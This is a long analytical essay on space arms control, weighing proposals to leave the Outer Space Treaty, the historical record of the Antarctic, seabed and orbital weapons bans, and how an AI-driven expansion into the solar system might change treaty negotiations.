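The space-based interceptors now planned for Golden Dome are lawful under the Outer Space Treaty, but they would have violated Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is no longer in force. Article V banned such interceptors for thirty years, when they were too expensive or too unreliable to deploy anyway.

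### The case for leaving the Outer Space Treaty

Some American conservatives now want the United States to use Article XVI to withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty. Lintaro Donovan, a Dartmouth graduate, argues for this in The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic*, which Blaze Media, a larger conservative outlet, reprinted as *Trump’s space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (2026). He cites the commercial and security aims of the White House's December 2025 executive order on space policy, but withdrawal is his own proposal.

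Donovan's economic argument is that helium-3 and other lunar minerals will soon be worth mining, and that companies will invest more if a government can give them secure title. Article II prevents this. If the United States left the treaty, it could claim territory on the Moon and lease plots much as it leases federal land. Donovan thinks miners with billions of dollars at stake would discourage their governments from fighting.

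On security, he argues that China and Russia already act "as if the treaty did not exist", citing Chinese satellites that practise "dogfighting" and the suspected Russian nuclear weapon. He says withdrawal would let the United States "legally and openly develop the same capabilities" and might restore the balance with its rivals. He accepts that they might then leave as well.

Donovan's economic argument is the better of the two, since non-appropriation does rule out the title he wants. But since 2015 American law has let companies own and sell what they extract in space. By leaving the treaty, the United States could add a claim to the ground itself, but the 117 remaining parties would have no reason to recognise it. Many lawyers also think that non-appropriation has become customary law, which would bind the United States even outside the treaty. Donovan also hopes that commerce will keep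 the peace, but at Hope Bay overlapping claims led to gunfire over land where there was no mining.

His security argument mostly overlooks what Article IV permits. Satellites that practise combat manoeuvres are lawful, so they are poor evidence that China ignores the treaty, and the United States may build its own without leaving. What withdrawal would newly allow is nuclear weapons in orbit, and bases and weapons tests on the Moon. It would also weaken the legal case against Russia. If Moscow followed Washington out, it could station a nuclear weapon in orbit without breaking the treaty, and the United States has more satellites to lose than anyone else. (The Limited Test Ban Treaty would still forbid both countries to explode one there, but that treaty has a three-month exit of its own.)

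Donovan is right that leaving would be easy, because the precedents favour the president. He cites *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case in which senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court dismissed it, although only four of the nine justices called the question a political one that courts cannot decide. When President Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Donovan leaves out this suit when he says that Congress and the courts did not object.

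### Permanent or temporary?

Donovan thinks the 1967 treaty has outlived the circumstances it was written for. The philosopher William MacAskill has a similar worry about rules in general. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that advanced AI could make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely, so a mistake in an early law or treaty might never be corrected. Unlike Donovan, he proposes reauthorization clauses for major new laws and institutions, so that they lapse after a set period unless governments renew them.

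The period could be a set number of years, such as twenty, or it could end after a certain amount of computation, which MacAskill calls "subjective" time. If AI compressed a century of research into five years, a twenty-year rule might come up for review long after the conditions it was written for had changed, whereas a limit on computation would bring the review forward. He also suggests norms that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

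MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the multilateral organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill says that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, since they could expect to bargain again. He also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth "belongs always to the living generation".

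MacAskill thinks temporary rules suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as how to use space resources. He does not discuss weapons bans, for which an end date is more dangerous. Suppose states ban a weapon for twenty years and it takes eight years to develop. A government that expects its rivals to deploy the weapon when the ban ends has to start work by the twelfth year. If the rivals expect that, they have a reason to start in the eleventh. The ban still keeps the weapon out of the banned area for twenty years, but it prevents an arms race for much less time.

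When a weapons ban comes up for renewal, the state that most wants the weapon gets what it wants by refusing. Intelsat's members, by contrast, each had a reason to compromise on permanent terms, because failing to agree would have put at risk a satellite network they all used.

The belief that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048 hints at how governments and the public behave when they expect a ban to end. Daily Maverick (2024) mapped the seismic surveys Russia has carried out around Antarctica since the ban took effect in 1998. Such surveys are lawful as scientific research, but they can also locate oil, so people who think the ban will soon expire naturally suspect that Russia is preparing for its end.

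A permanent ban with a one-year exit also gives states time to prepare, which partly weakens the objection to end dates. But a state that wants to escape a permanent ban must give notice, explain itself and take the blame, as the United States did in 2001, whereas under an expiring ban the states that want to keep it must assemble the votes. They can succeed, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a conference due after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, but nearly all of them had promised not to have nuclear weapons, and most were content to keep that promise.

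Whether a ban should expire depends largely on which mistake would be harder to undo. States can later repeal a weapons ban that proves unnecessary, unless they have built AI systems to enforce it forever, a possibility that matters most for settlements around other stars. But if they let a useful ban lapse, weapons may be in place by the time they regret it, and removing weapons is harder than keeping them out. That favours weapons bans with no end date. MacAskill's case for revisiting the terms is much stronger for resources, because a bad permanent rule could misallocate the wealth of the whole solar system.

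The Madrid Protocol suggests how a treaty could combine a fixed review date with a lasting ban. Any voting state can demand a conference after fifty years, but the ban stays if the conference fails. A space treaty could apply that rule to weapons and put its mining terms in a separate agreement that lapses unless the parties renew it, so that a dispute over ice or metal would not also end the weapons ban.

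## Did the treaties keep the weapons out?

A permanent ban is worth having only if bans of this kind work. The argument that the four treaties show they do, and that states could use them as a model for an AI-driven expansion, has four premises:

1. The weapons that the treaties banned stayed out of the places they cover.
2. The treaties were part of the reason.
3. States can reproduce the conditions that made the treaties work before an AI-driven expansion in the solar system.
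4. A ban made then would also hold between settlements around distant stars.

The first two premises concern the past, so they can be tested against the historical record. The other two depend heavily on the second, because if states would have kept the weapons out without any treaty, they have little reason to copy one.

### The record so far

As far as outsiders can tell, the first premise is true. Nobody has found a nuclear weapon that a state deliberately placed in Antarctica, on the deep seabed, in orbit or on the Moon, although a few lie on the ocean floor in wrecked submarines. Buono writes in *The Province of All Mankind* that no nation has broken the Outer Space Treaty's rule on nuclear weapons. The suspected Russian satellite would break that rule only if Russia launched it.

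The evidence that the treaties kept weapons out is strongest for Antarctica, where inspectors have looked. For orbit, it depends on national intelligence, and American officials admitted in 1967 that they might miss a few warheads. Many Soviet military secrets came out after 1991, and none revealed a warhead in orbit, which is some reassurance about the Cold War but doesn't cover later launches. The Moon's clean record is the weakest evidence because only twelve people have ever stood there, so states have had almost no opportunity to break the ban on lunar bases.

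The premise is also limited to the weapons that the treaties banned. Anti-satellite weapons with conventional charges were lawful, and the Soviet Union tested them in orbit.

### The sceptics' case

The historian Walter McDougall, writing during the argument over President Reagan's missile defence plans, granted that the Outer Space Treaty had helped developing countries start space programmes. As protection against weapons, he called it "all show and no substance". He mocked the diplomats for celebrating as if astronauts "armed with flags, ray guns, and theodolites" would otherwise have fought over the Moon. (A theodolite is a surveyor's instrument.)

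The political scientist Everett Dolman is harsher, calling the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time and held back Soviet expansion. He describes the negotiations as "a perverse competition of who could out-cooperate whom" and sees the treaty as a Cold War move that each government made for its own benefit.

The two criticisms partly conflict, because a treaty that checked Soviet expansion had some effect, whatever its negotiators wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments have usually pursued more than one at once. Dolman may therefore be right about the motives even if the treaty had an effect.

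The most damaging claim is that states banned only what they did not want. The *Chicago Tribune* made it at the time, remarking that there were no "wars of liberation" brewing on Jupiter. In August 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, made the general argument, complaining that academics invent agreements as if hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

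*Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972) quotes Cyrus Vance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, telling the Senate in 1967 that nuclear weapons in orbit would be "inaccurate, costly, and dangerous" and less effective than existing missiles. General Wheeler told the same hearings that military work in space would grow. He could support the treaty because it did not restrict the satellites and anti-satellite research he cared about.

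The Soviet evidence is similar. *The Province of All Mankind* describes a 1991 report by Russia's missile forces that attributed the slowdown of the fractional orbital weapon to America's lack of an effective missile defence. The Soviet Union had less need for a warhead that took a longer route when there was no effective defence to avoid.

Lunar orbit also supports the sceptics' case. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Moon Agreement, so they may legally put conventional weapons there, but none is known to have done so. Some places evidently remain free of weapons without a treaty, because weapons would be useless there.

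### Plans for the Moon and orbit

Some American officers wanted weapons in space. In 1959 the Army completed Project Horizon, a plan of more than 400 pages for a military base on the Moon. As *The Province of All Mankind* recounts, up to twelve men would have lived in metal tanks sunk into the surface, with a nuclear reactor for power. The Army thought construction could start in 1964 and take as little as two years, and asked for the same kind of priority as the wartime atomic bomb project. It argued that a force on the Moon would deter war because an enemy could hardly destroy it in a surprise attack.

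The Air Force wanted a base too. From 1958 it commissioned studies from aerospace companies, and Boeing's alone filled at least 35 technical reports and 1,596 pages, according to The Space Review. Boeing designed its base mainly for observation but, like several other contractors, also favoured putting nuclear missiles in underground silos on the Moon, another article in The Space Review reports. It expected to send about ten times as many people as Apollo did for roughly the same money. Much of this work is still secret, as The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit* notes, so historians may be underestimating it.

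In January 1958, Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force explained the appeal of a missile base on the Moon. Because the Moon's gravity is weak, a missile would need only a fifth or a sixth as much energy to fly from the Moon to the Earth as to go the other way. An attack from Earth would take 48 hours to reach the base, so its crew could take shelter and fire back. He expected an American base there within ten years.

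Scientists found these arguments weak. Lee DuBridge, Caltech's president, asked why anyone would fire missiles from 240,000 miles away when every likely target was within 5,000 miles of a launcher on Earth. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke pointed out that the long flight would give the enemy more time to prepare. The engineer Simon Ramo said that space was new, "but so is the bottom of the ocean", and that newness was no reason to put missiles in a place.

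By 1967 most of the plans had been abandoned. The lunar bases and bombardment satellites never got past preliminary studies. The Pentagon cancelled Dyna-Soar, a military space plane, in 1963 after spending $400 million on it, because nobody could say clearly what it was for. A planning report for President Johnson in early 1964 questioned whether space was the key to military power and warned of "a point of diminishing returns". These projects ended at least three years before the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, so the treaty cannot have stopped them.

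Buono argues that the treaty completed a campaign that began in the 1950s. Earlier steps included civilian control of NASA, a UN committee on space, the test ban and the resolutions of 1961 and 1963. He accepts that cost and engineering problems did much to discourage weapons in space, but thinks politics and ethics did as much. Each superpower claimed to be the better leader for humanity's future, and much of the public expected that future to be in space, so weapons there were bad publicity. The United States also wanted other countries to tolerate its spy satellites, which it could more easily defend as "passive" if it had no bombs in orbit.

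This convincingly explains why the plans lost. It supports the second premise less well, because a government worried about publicity and its spy satellites might have kept bombs out of orbit without a treaty. Buono thinks rivalry might otherwise have driven governments towards the Air Force's vision, but he offers this only as reasonable speculation.

The law did block at least two projects. In 1967 some officers wanted a nuclear-armed missile defence in orbit, but the State Department said it would violate the new treaty. The second project was Orion, a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, whose end Buono blames on President Kennedy's campaign for a test ban. Orion was a propulsion scheme and the test ban is a different treaty, but the case shows that a legal rule could stop something engineers were eager to build.

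The historian Hal Brands presents the Outer Space Treaty as part of a successful effort by the Johnson administration against the arms race, and argues that this effort created the atmosphere for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on missiles. The timing is consistent with his account, but also with the possibility that better relations between Washington and Moscow produced all of these agreements.

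General Wheeler made a more modest and more believable claim when he told the senators that "psychological and world opinion factors" might restrain a state thinking of breaking the treaty. Opponents of space weapons did cite the treaty in later debates, including those over anti-satellite weapons and Reagan's defence plans, but they did not stop the tests or the research.

### Weapons wanted only if the rival has them

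Many of the officers who planned for space wanted weapons there mainly because they expected Soviet ones, a motive both camps tend to miss by assuming that a government either wants a weapon or does not. The Project Horizon report warned that if hostile forces reached the Moon first, they could resist American landings. General Donald Putt of the Air Force told Congress in 1958 that the United States needed the ability to control space but need not use it, and he hoped that all nations would join in keeping space peaceful. American interest in an Antarctic ban also came partly from fear of what the Soviets might do there first.

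Suppose two governments both prefer an empty Moon to one with two rival bases, but each would rather build a base than be the only one without. Neither has a reason to build if each is confident that the other will stay away, but if either has doubts, both have a reason to hurry. A treaty can then keep the Moon empty by making each government's intentions clearer to the other, without either giving up anything it wanted for its own sake.

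The sceptics' claim, even if true, therefore doesn't settle the second premise. States may have banned only weapons they did not want, and the ban may still have kept them from wanting those weapons later. But it could do this only if each side believed the other's promise, and the United States accepted the orbital ban without any right to check compliance.

### When inspection reveals too much

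Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when a deal to stop would leave all of them richer. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state can remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors. They therefore ask why states usually refuse to let them in.

Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. A deal without inspectors can hold if

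δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having a deal, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for keeping it. G is what the cheat would gain from the finished weapon, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

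Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and δ is ignored. If G is 8, the right side is negative, so the state would stay unarmed even without a deal. If G is 15, it would arm without a deal, but the reward is enough to stop it even if its rival detects nothing until the weapon is finished. If G is 60, the deal fails unless the rival has at least about a 45 percent chance of detecting the effort before the weapon is finished.

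A state needs inspectors when its own spies and satellites cannot gather enough information to expose cheating. The inspected state will refuse if what the inspectors learn would help its rival attack it or win an arms race. A deal is possible only if inspectors can see enough to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which anyone could see under construction. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few munitions it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, but later realised that it could not safely accept them itself. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory,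 a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

The trade-off is mild in Antarctica, where states keep few secrets, and would have been mild on an empty Moon. That helps explain why Washington could ask for full access in both places. On the seabed, states reduced the need for inspectors by banning only large, conspicuous installations.

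The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is harder to explain. Inspectors would have exposed spy satellites, and American sensors could not reliably identify a warhead. By this reasoning the ban should have failed unless the temptation to cheat was small, and Vance's low opinion of orbital bombs suggests that it was. Coe and Vaynman exclude cases where a state would not arm anyway, because no deal is needed. The sceptics, in effect, treat the orbital ban as one of those cases.

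The model may even understate the risk in orbit, because it assumes that everyone learns of a weapon as soon as it is finished, which might not be true of a warhead hidden in a satellite. States also have more reason to hide a warhead there now that it could threaten satellites as well as cities, so the ban needs better monitoring than it did in 1967.

### Machines with two uses

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The second measure matters because inspectors see more secrets when a technology is widely used.

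| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: states can agree but restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection but can tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". A net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a net for capturing a rival's satellite, so a ban on the weapon might also rule out the cleanup tool. An inspector who came close enough to tell them apart could also learn much else. They use the dead zone to explain why the superpowers failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

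Sceptics tend to overlook the theory's explanation for the form the treaties took. Antarctica had almost no civilian economy for a complete ban to damage. On the seabed, military and scientific sensors were hard to tell apart, but the United States also wanted to keep its listening systems, so it is unclear from that case which reason mattered more.

The ban on warheads in orbit fits the theory less well. Nuclear technology has few uses, but a satellite carrying a warhead belongs to the most difficult group in the table. States agreed anyway, which again suggests that they didn't expect anyone to be strongly tempted to put warheads there. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that technology is only one influence on arms control. Vaynman adds in a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty about domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can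 make a deal possible.

### Places where states wanted weapons

Bans have done worse where governments clearly wanted weapons. In October 1957 Adam Rapacki, Poland's foreign minister, proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of Central Europe. The United States and its allies rejected the plan because they relied on such weapons to defend the region.

The Arctic, with its submarines and sovereign coasts, has no demilitarization treaty, partly by choice. Musto notes that the Arctic Council, the region's main forum, may not discuss military matters, and that in 2008 five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, declared that the ocean needed no comprehensive new legal regime. Both countries have increased their military activity there as the ice melts.

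Latin America is the best evidence that such bans can also work in inhabited places. States there opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature on 14 February 1967, less than five years after the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. By late 1971, 22 states had signed it and 19 had ratified or acceded. No state in the region has built a nuclear weapon. But the countries most tempted to build one were the last to be bound by the treaty. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear programmes, accepted it fully only in 1994, after settling their rivalry in separate agreements. Cuba waited until 2002. The treaty probably helped make their restraint permanent, but it did not produce that restraint alone.

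The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is an older test, covering Pacific islands that navies considered valuable. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. In return, the three powers agreed in Article XIX to build no new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa. The article froze existing defences, so it was only partly preventive. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the article lapsed with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936.

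The ban therefore ended when one party came to want a larger fleet than the treaty allowed. Guam shows that a place can stay unarmed without a treaty, so a lack of weapons does not by itself show that a treaty is working. In 1939 the US House of Representatives refused to pay for harbour works on the island, although no treaty any longer forbade them, and Guam was still almost undefended when Japan captured it in December 1941.

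### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a weapon that a government wanted, could afford and gave up because of a treaty. The orbital missile defence of 1967 comes closest, but historians would need to know whether the Pentagon would have paid for it if the State Department had not objected. Soviet records would be even more useful, because so little is known about how Moscow took the law into account. The 1991 report is only one document, and the missile forces that wrote it had no particular reason to credit diplomats.

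Another way to test whether a treaty restrained governments is to look at what they do just outside its ban. The seabed treaty seems to have held back little, since no state is known to have put missiles even in the coastal strip where the treaty allows them. In orbit, states have tested weapons right up to the legal limit. This doesn't show that the treaty restrained them, because the superpowers drew the limit to allow weapons they already planned and would have stayed within it anyway.

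Weapons that engineers thought of after 1967 are better evidence, because nobody could have written the treaty to avoid restricting them. Excalibur, the X-ray laser of the 1980s, would have stayed on the ground until an attack began and then been launched. If its designers chose this to comply with Article IV, the treaty changed a weapon that the government wanted, but it had no such effect if they chose it only because a device in orbit is easy to destroy. Documents might show that they had both reasons.

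The evidence so far supports a weak form of the second premise. In orbit and on the seabed, the treaties mostly confirmed a restraint that required little sacrifice, blocked a few projects and made it easier for each side to believe that the other would hold back. The case is stronger in Antarctica, where an Argentine party had fired over the heads of a British one before the treaty removed much of the reason for such clashes. None of the four treaties has yet held back a major power that badly wanted the banned weapon.

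Immediately after listing the faults of orbital weapons, Vance told the Senate that better technology might remove some of them. Missile defences later went through such a change, and the United States left the treaty that banned them in space when they began to look useful. Russia's suspected satellite may be the next test. If Russia launches a warhead into orbit, sceptics will have strong evidence that the ban on doing so lasted only while nobody wanted to break it. If it never does, the treaty's defenders will have much weaker evidence, because Russia may never have meant to launch one.

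## Agreeing before AI-driven expansion in the solar system

The third premise is that states can, before an AI-driven expansion begins, reproduce the conditions that made the old treaties work. Governments in the 1950s and 1960s had years to negotiate about places that nobody could yet use and that seemed to be worth little. For space and the seabed, agreement mainly required the consent of two powers, and neither was so far ahead that it could ignore the other. An intelligence explosion could change all of these conditions, so it matters a good deal whether governments act before it starts.

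### Why automated industry might reach space soon

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, whose research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it, but once AI does about as much research as people do, the total would grow far faster.

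They also expect industry to grow explosively. If AI can design and run robots, and the robots can build factories that make more robots, output no longer depends on the number of human workers. Such an industry would eventually run short of energy and land on Earth, and space has much more of both.

The cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen over four decades from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. SpaceX is aiming for about $10. The guide also describes probes that could copy themselves using local materials. If similar machines could work on the Moon or an asteroid, a few launches might be enough to start an industry there.

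Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Space industry would need many such experiments, so it could lag well behind advances in software.

Experts also disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and how fast it would be. In *Idea*, a note published by the research group Forethought on how to govern such an explosion, MacAskill (2026) says his best guess is that it would build up over several months or a few years. A reader commenting on the note there replied that most people, including world leaders, do not believe an explosion is inevitable. The reader worried that governments might wait for one that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

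### What a first mover could gain without weapons

The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth catches very little of its light. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a circle with an area of πR². The Sun's total output is therefore larger than the Earth's share by a factor of

4πd² / πR² = 4(d/R)².

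Earth is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun and has a radius of 6,371 kilometres, so the Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought rounds this to a billion and concludes that a country or company that took these resources first could outgrow and dominate the others without any military action.

A small early lead in space industry could become permanent once all the sunlight is in use. Suppose two states have industries in space that double in size every six months, and one starts a year before the other. The leader is then always four times as large. If both keep growing until they have used all the sunlight, the leader ends up with 80 percent of it. A two-year lead would give it 94 percent. An industry that began with as much energy as the whole Earth receives would need 31 doublings, or about fifteen and a half years, to use the Sun's entire output.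 Real growth would not be this smooth, and the second state might interfere.

No weapons ban, including Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, limits how many solar collectors, mines or factories a state can build in space. The treaty's rule against national appropriation might apply if a state filled an orbit so completely that nobody else could use it, but no government has tested that interpretation.

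Unequal growth would also weaken the weapons ban. A state with a thousand times as many factories as its rivals could comply for decades, withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and then produce more weapons in a month than they could in a lifetime. Its rivals would know this, so it might get its way without building any. The treaties' drafters did not have to worry about this because no state had industry on the Moon in 1967.

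### How the old conditions would change

Lawyers began thinking about space long before governments could reach it. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Belgian lawyer Emil Laude predicted a "Law of Space" in 1910, and Vladimir Mandl of Czechoslovakia published the first book on the subject in 1932, 25 years before Sputnik.

Governments still left the treaty rather late. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, said that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. A Soviet probe landed there within six weeks. In May, Johnson (1966) said, "We should not lose time". In June, Goldberg (1966) wrote in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* that progress in space was too fast to allow any delay.

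The treaty entered into force 17 months after Johnson proposed it, which is fast by diplomatic standards. If technology had been advancing ten times as quickly, about 14 years' worth of progress would have happened in those 17 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same acceleration to the Cuban missile crisis and find that President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

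Governments could have much more time than this if they started now, since researchers have already described the problem. Forethought suggests that governments don't take it seriously because they see very rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Heavy industry would at least give some warning, because a government can see a rival building launch sites and power stations but may not notice an improvement in software.

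When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, no other country could put people or machines on the Moon, so objections from India and others had little effect. China and India have since landed spacecraft there. An intelligence explosion could again reduce the number of states whose consent matters, because few have the computing power to lead one. If only the United States and China could expand into the solar system, an agreement between them might be enough.

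Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early on. They would lose much of it once the leading state could make everything itself.

The value of what is at stake is probably the condition that would change most. The superpowers gave up orbital bombs that their own officials considered inferior to missiles. After an intelligence explosion, states would be bargaining over nearly all the energy and raw materials in the solar system.

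Almost no government is currently counting on these resources, though. The reader who commented on MacAskill's note pointed out that some countries might make larger concessions because they think they will never have to honour them. Their disbelief might therefore help negotiations, if governments could be persuaded to negotiate at all. But a government can easily abandon a promise it never expected to have to keep, as the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests.

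In 1967 each superpower could respond to the other's space weapons with its own, so both had something to gain from mutual restraint. A state far ahead in AI would gain little from its rivals' restraint and have little to fear from their retaliation. MacAskill therefore wants negotiations to begin before one country has far more power than the rest, while other states could still threaten to steal the leader's AI models, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons.

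He also thinks that states could restrain one another step by step. The United States might promise to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year and keep its word, and China might then do the same. Game theorists call this an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each side could gain by cheating once, but cooperates because the other can retaliate in the next round. This works only if cheating in a single round does not give the cheater a decisive lead. A hidden breakthrough in AI software might give such a lead, but a few extra power stations probably would not, so the approach best suits limits on visible industry.

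The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for an agreement made well before an intelligence explosion. Governments would still have time and rough parity, and would not yet have plans that depended on the asteroids. The premise is much less plausible if governments start negotiating once the explosion is under way.

### Thresholds and approval for large claims

Forethought suggests two possible triggers for new rules, a space economy worth 1 percent of the Earth's and the start of an intelligence explosion. A government that considers either event unlikely gives up little by agreeing to rules that depend on it. The Moon Agreement tied its mining regime to mining becoming feasible, but the parties did not say how to measure feasibility. A better agreement would set a numerical threshold and specify in advance the terms that follow.

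Ordinary satellite businesses might come close to the 1 percent threshold without an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours values the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that it could exceed $1 trillion by 2040, while the world economy is worth somewhat more than $100 trillion. If an intelligence explosion did happen, the warning could be short. A space economy that doubled every six months would grow from 1 percent of today's world economy to equal it in about three years and four months. A measure of the energy or material that machines use beyond Earth orbit would better distinguish AI-driven expansion from ordinary satellite business.

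MacAskill also suggests requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses space resources, much as deep-seabed miners need a licence. To avoid repeating the quarrels over common heritage, states could begin by requiring approval only for large claims and decide later how to divide the profits. A plan to cover a tenth of the Moon with solar panels would then need approval, but a research station or a single ice mine would not.

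Such a rule needs to limit an owner's total holdings, or a company could avoid it by making a thousand small claims. MacAskill similarly recommends norms for small uses of space that would still work well at a large scale. Letting a company keep whatever it mines is harmless when it mines a few tonnes, but could give most of the asteroid belt to whoever had the first self-copying machines.

He also thinks small changes to new laws could matter later. The Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the rest of the solar system were an afterthought. New laws could include a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, perhaps without much opposition, since nobody expects to make such claims soon.

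### The convention proposal of 2026

MacAskill's note, which Forethought calls a work in progress that he does not plan to pursue, describes a way to negotiate many treaties at once. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting, and would hold a convention during that month. A panel of experts would decide when to start the pause, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Ideally, the pause would start before AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe but late enough for politicians to see what was coming. By then, AI systems might also be good enough to help the delegates deliberate.

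Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own AI development and did not, for example, steal models. The convention would draft treaties on subjects such as further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, solar power in space and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the main decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says was almost entirely the work of the United States.

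The nearest precedent is the Washington conference of 1959, where negotiations over Antarctica, a single, nearly empty continent, took six weeks even though diplomats had already settled the main principles. MacAskill's list has ten subjects to cover in a month, the last reserved for problems nobody has thought of yet. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost two years to get from their first drafts of the Seabed Treaty to the signing.

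His partial answer is that constitutional conventions usually do most of their drafting in advance and that delegates could extend the month if needed. A weapons ban might be the easiest part to finish, because delegates could take the text from Article 3 of the Moon Agreement and leave out the common heritage clause. Resource rules have no comparable text, so they would need the most work before the pause began.

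A month-long pause would also be useful only if AI advanced at certain speeds. If AI capabilities exploded within days, the convention might meet too late, although governments could arrange for the pause to start automatically at the threshold. If the change took decades, ordinary diplomacy could handle it. MacAskill thinks the speed will be somewhere in between. He also assumes that the United States will be more than a month ahead, since otherwise it could lose its lead during the pause.

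### President Tubman's moratorium

On 8 December 1966 William Tubman, the president of Liberia, called for a much longer pause, an international moratorium on space exploration. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, it would have lasted up to ten years. Nine days later Liberia's delegate, Angie Brooks, told a UN committee that it would last for a reasonable period, "possibly five years".

Tubman thought that people's knowledge had repeatedly grown faster than their understanding. His examples were the cotton gin, which he connected to slavery, and quantum mechanics, which he connected to the atomic bomb. He also argued that African countries should have a say because they would share the consequences of a space race they could not join, and he asked them to lead the negotiations for the moratorium.

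The United Nations' *First Committee, 1493rd Meeting* (1966) records that Brooks said the plan would let states continue any space project that an international agreement had accepted in advance. Weather and communications satellites could go ahead under international control. She argued that this supervision would make it virtually impossible to disguise the purpose of a launch. Some delegates had seen the possibility of such disguise as a weakness in the Outer Space Treaty. Countries could also spend some of the savings on fighting hunger and disease.

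Tubman's timing was bad. On the day he spoke, President Johnson's (1966) *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* confirmed that negotiators had agreed on the text of the Outer Space Treaty. No delegate who spoke after Brooks in the committee took up the moratorium, and the committee approved the treaty without objection that afternoon, with Liberia among the sponsors. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December.

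The committee's record does not explain why the superpowers ignored the idea, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. The treaty required them to give up bases and bombs they did not have, while Tubman wanted them to stop the race to the Moon, in which both had invested much money and prestige. He also wanted international supervision of launches, which would have put their spy satellites at risk. Liberia could offer nothing in return, and it supported the treaty anyway, so the superpowers lost nothing by ignoring its proposal.

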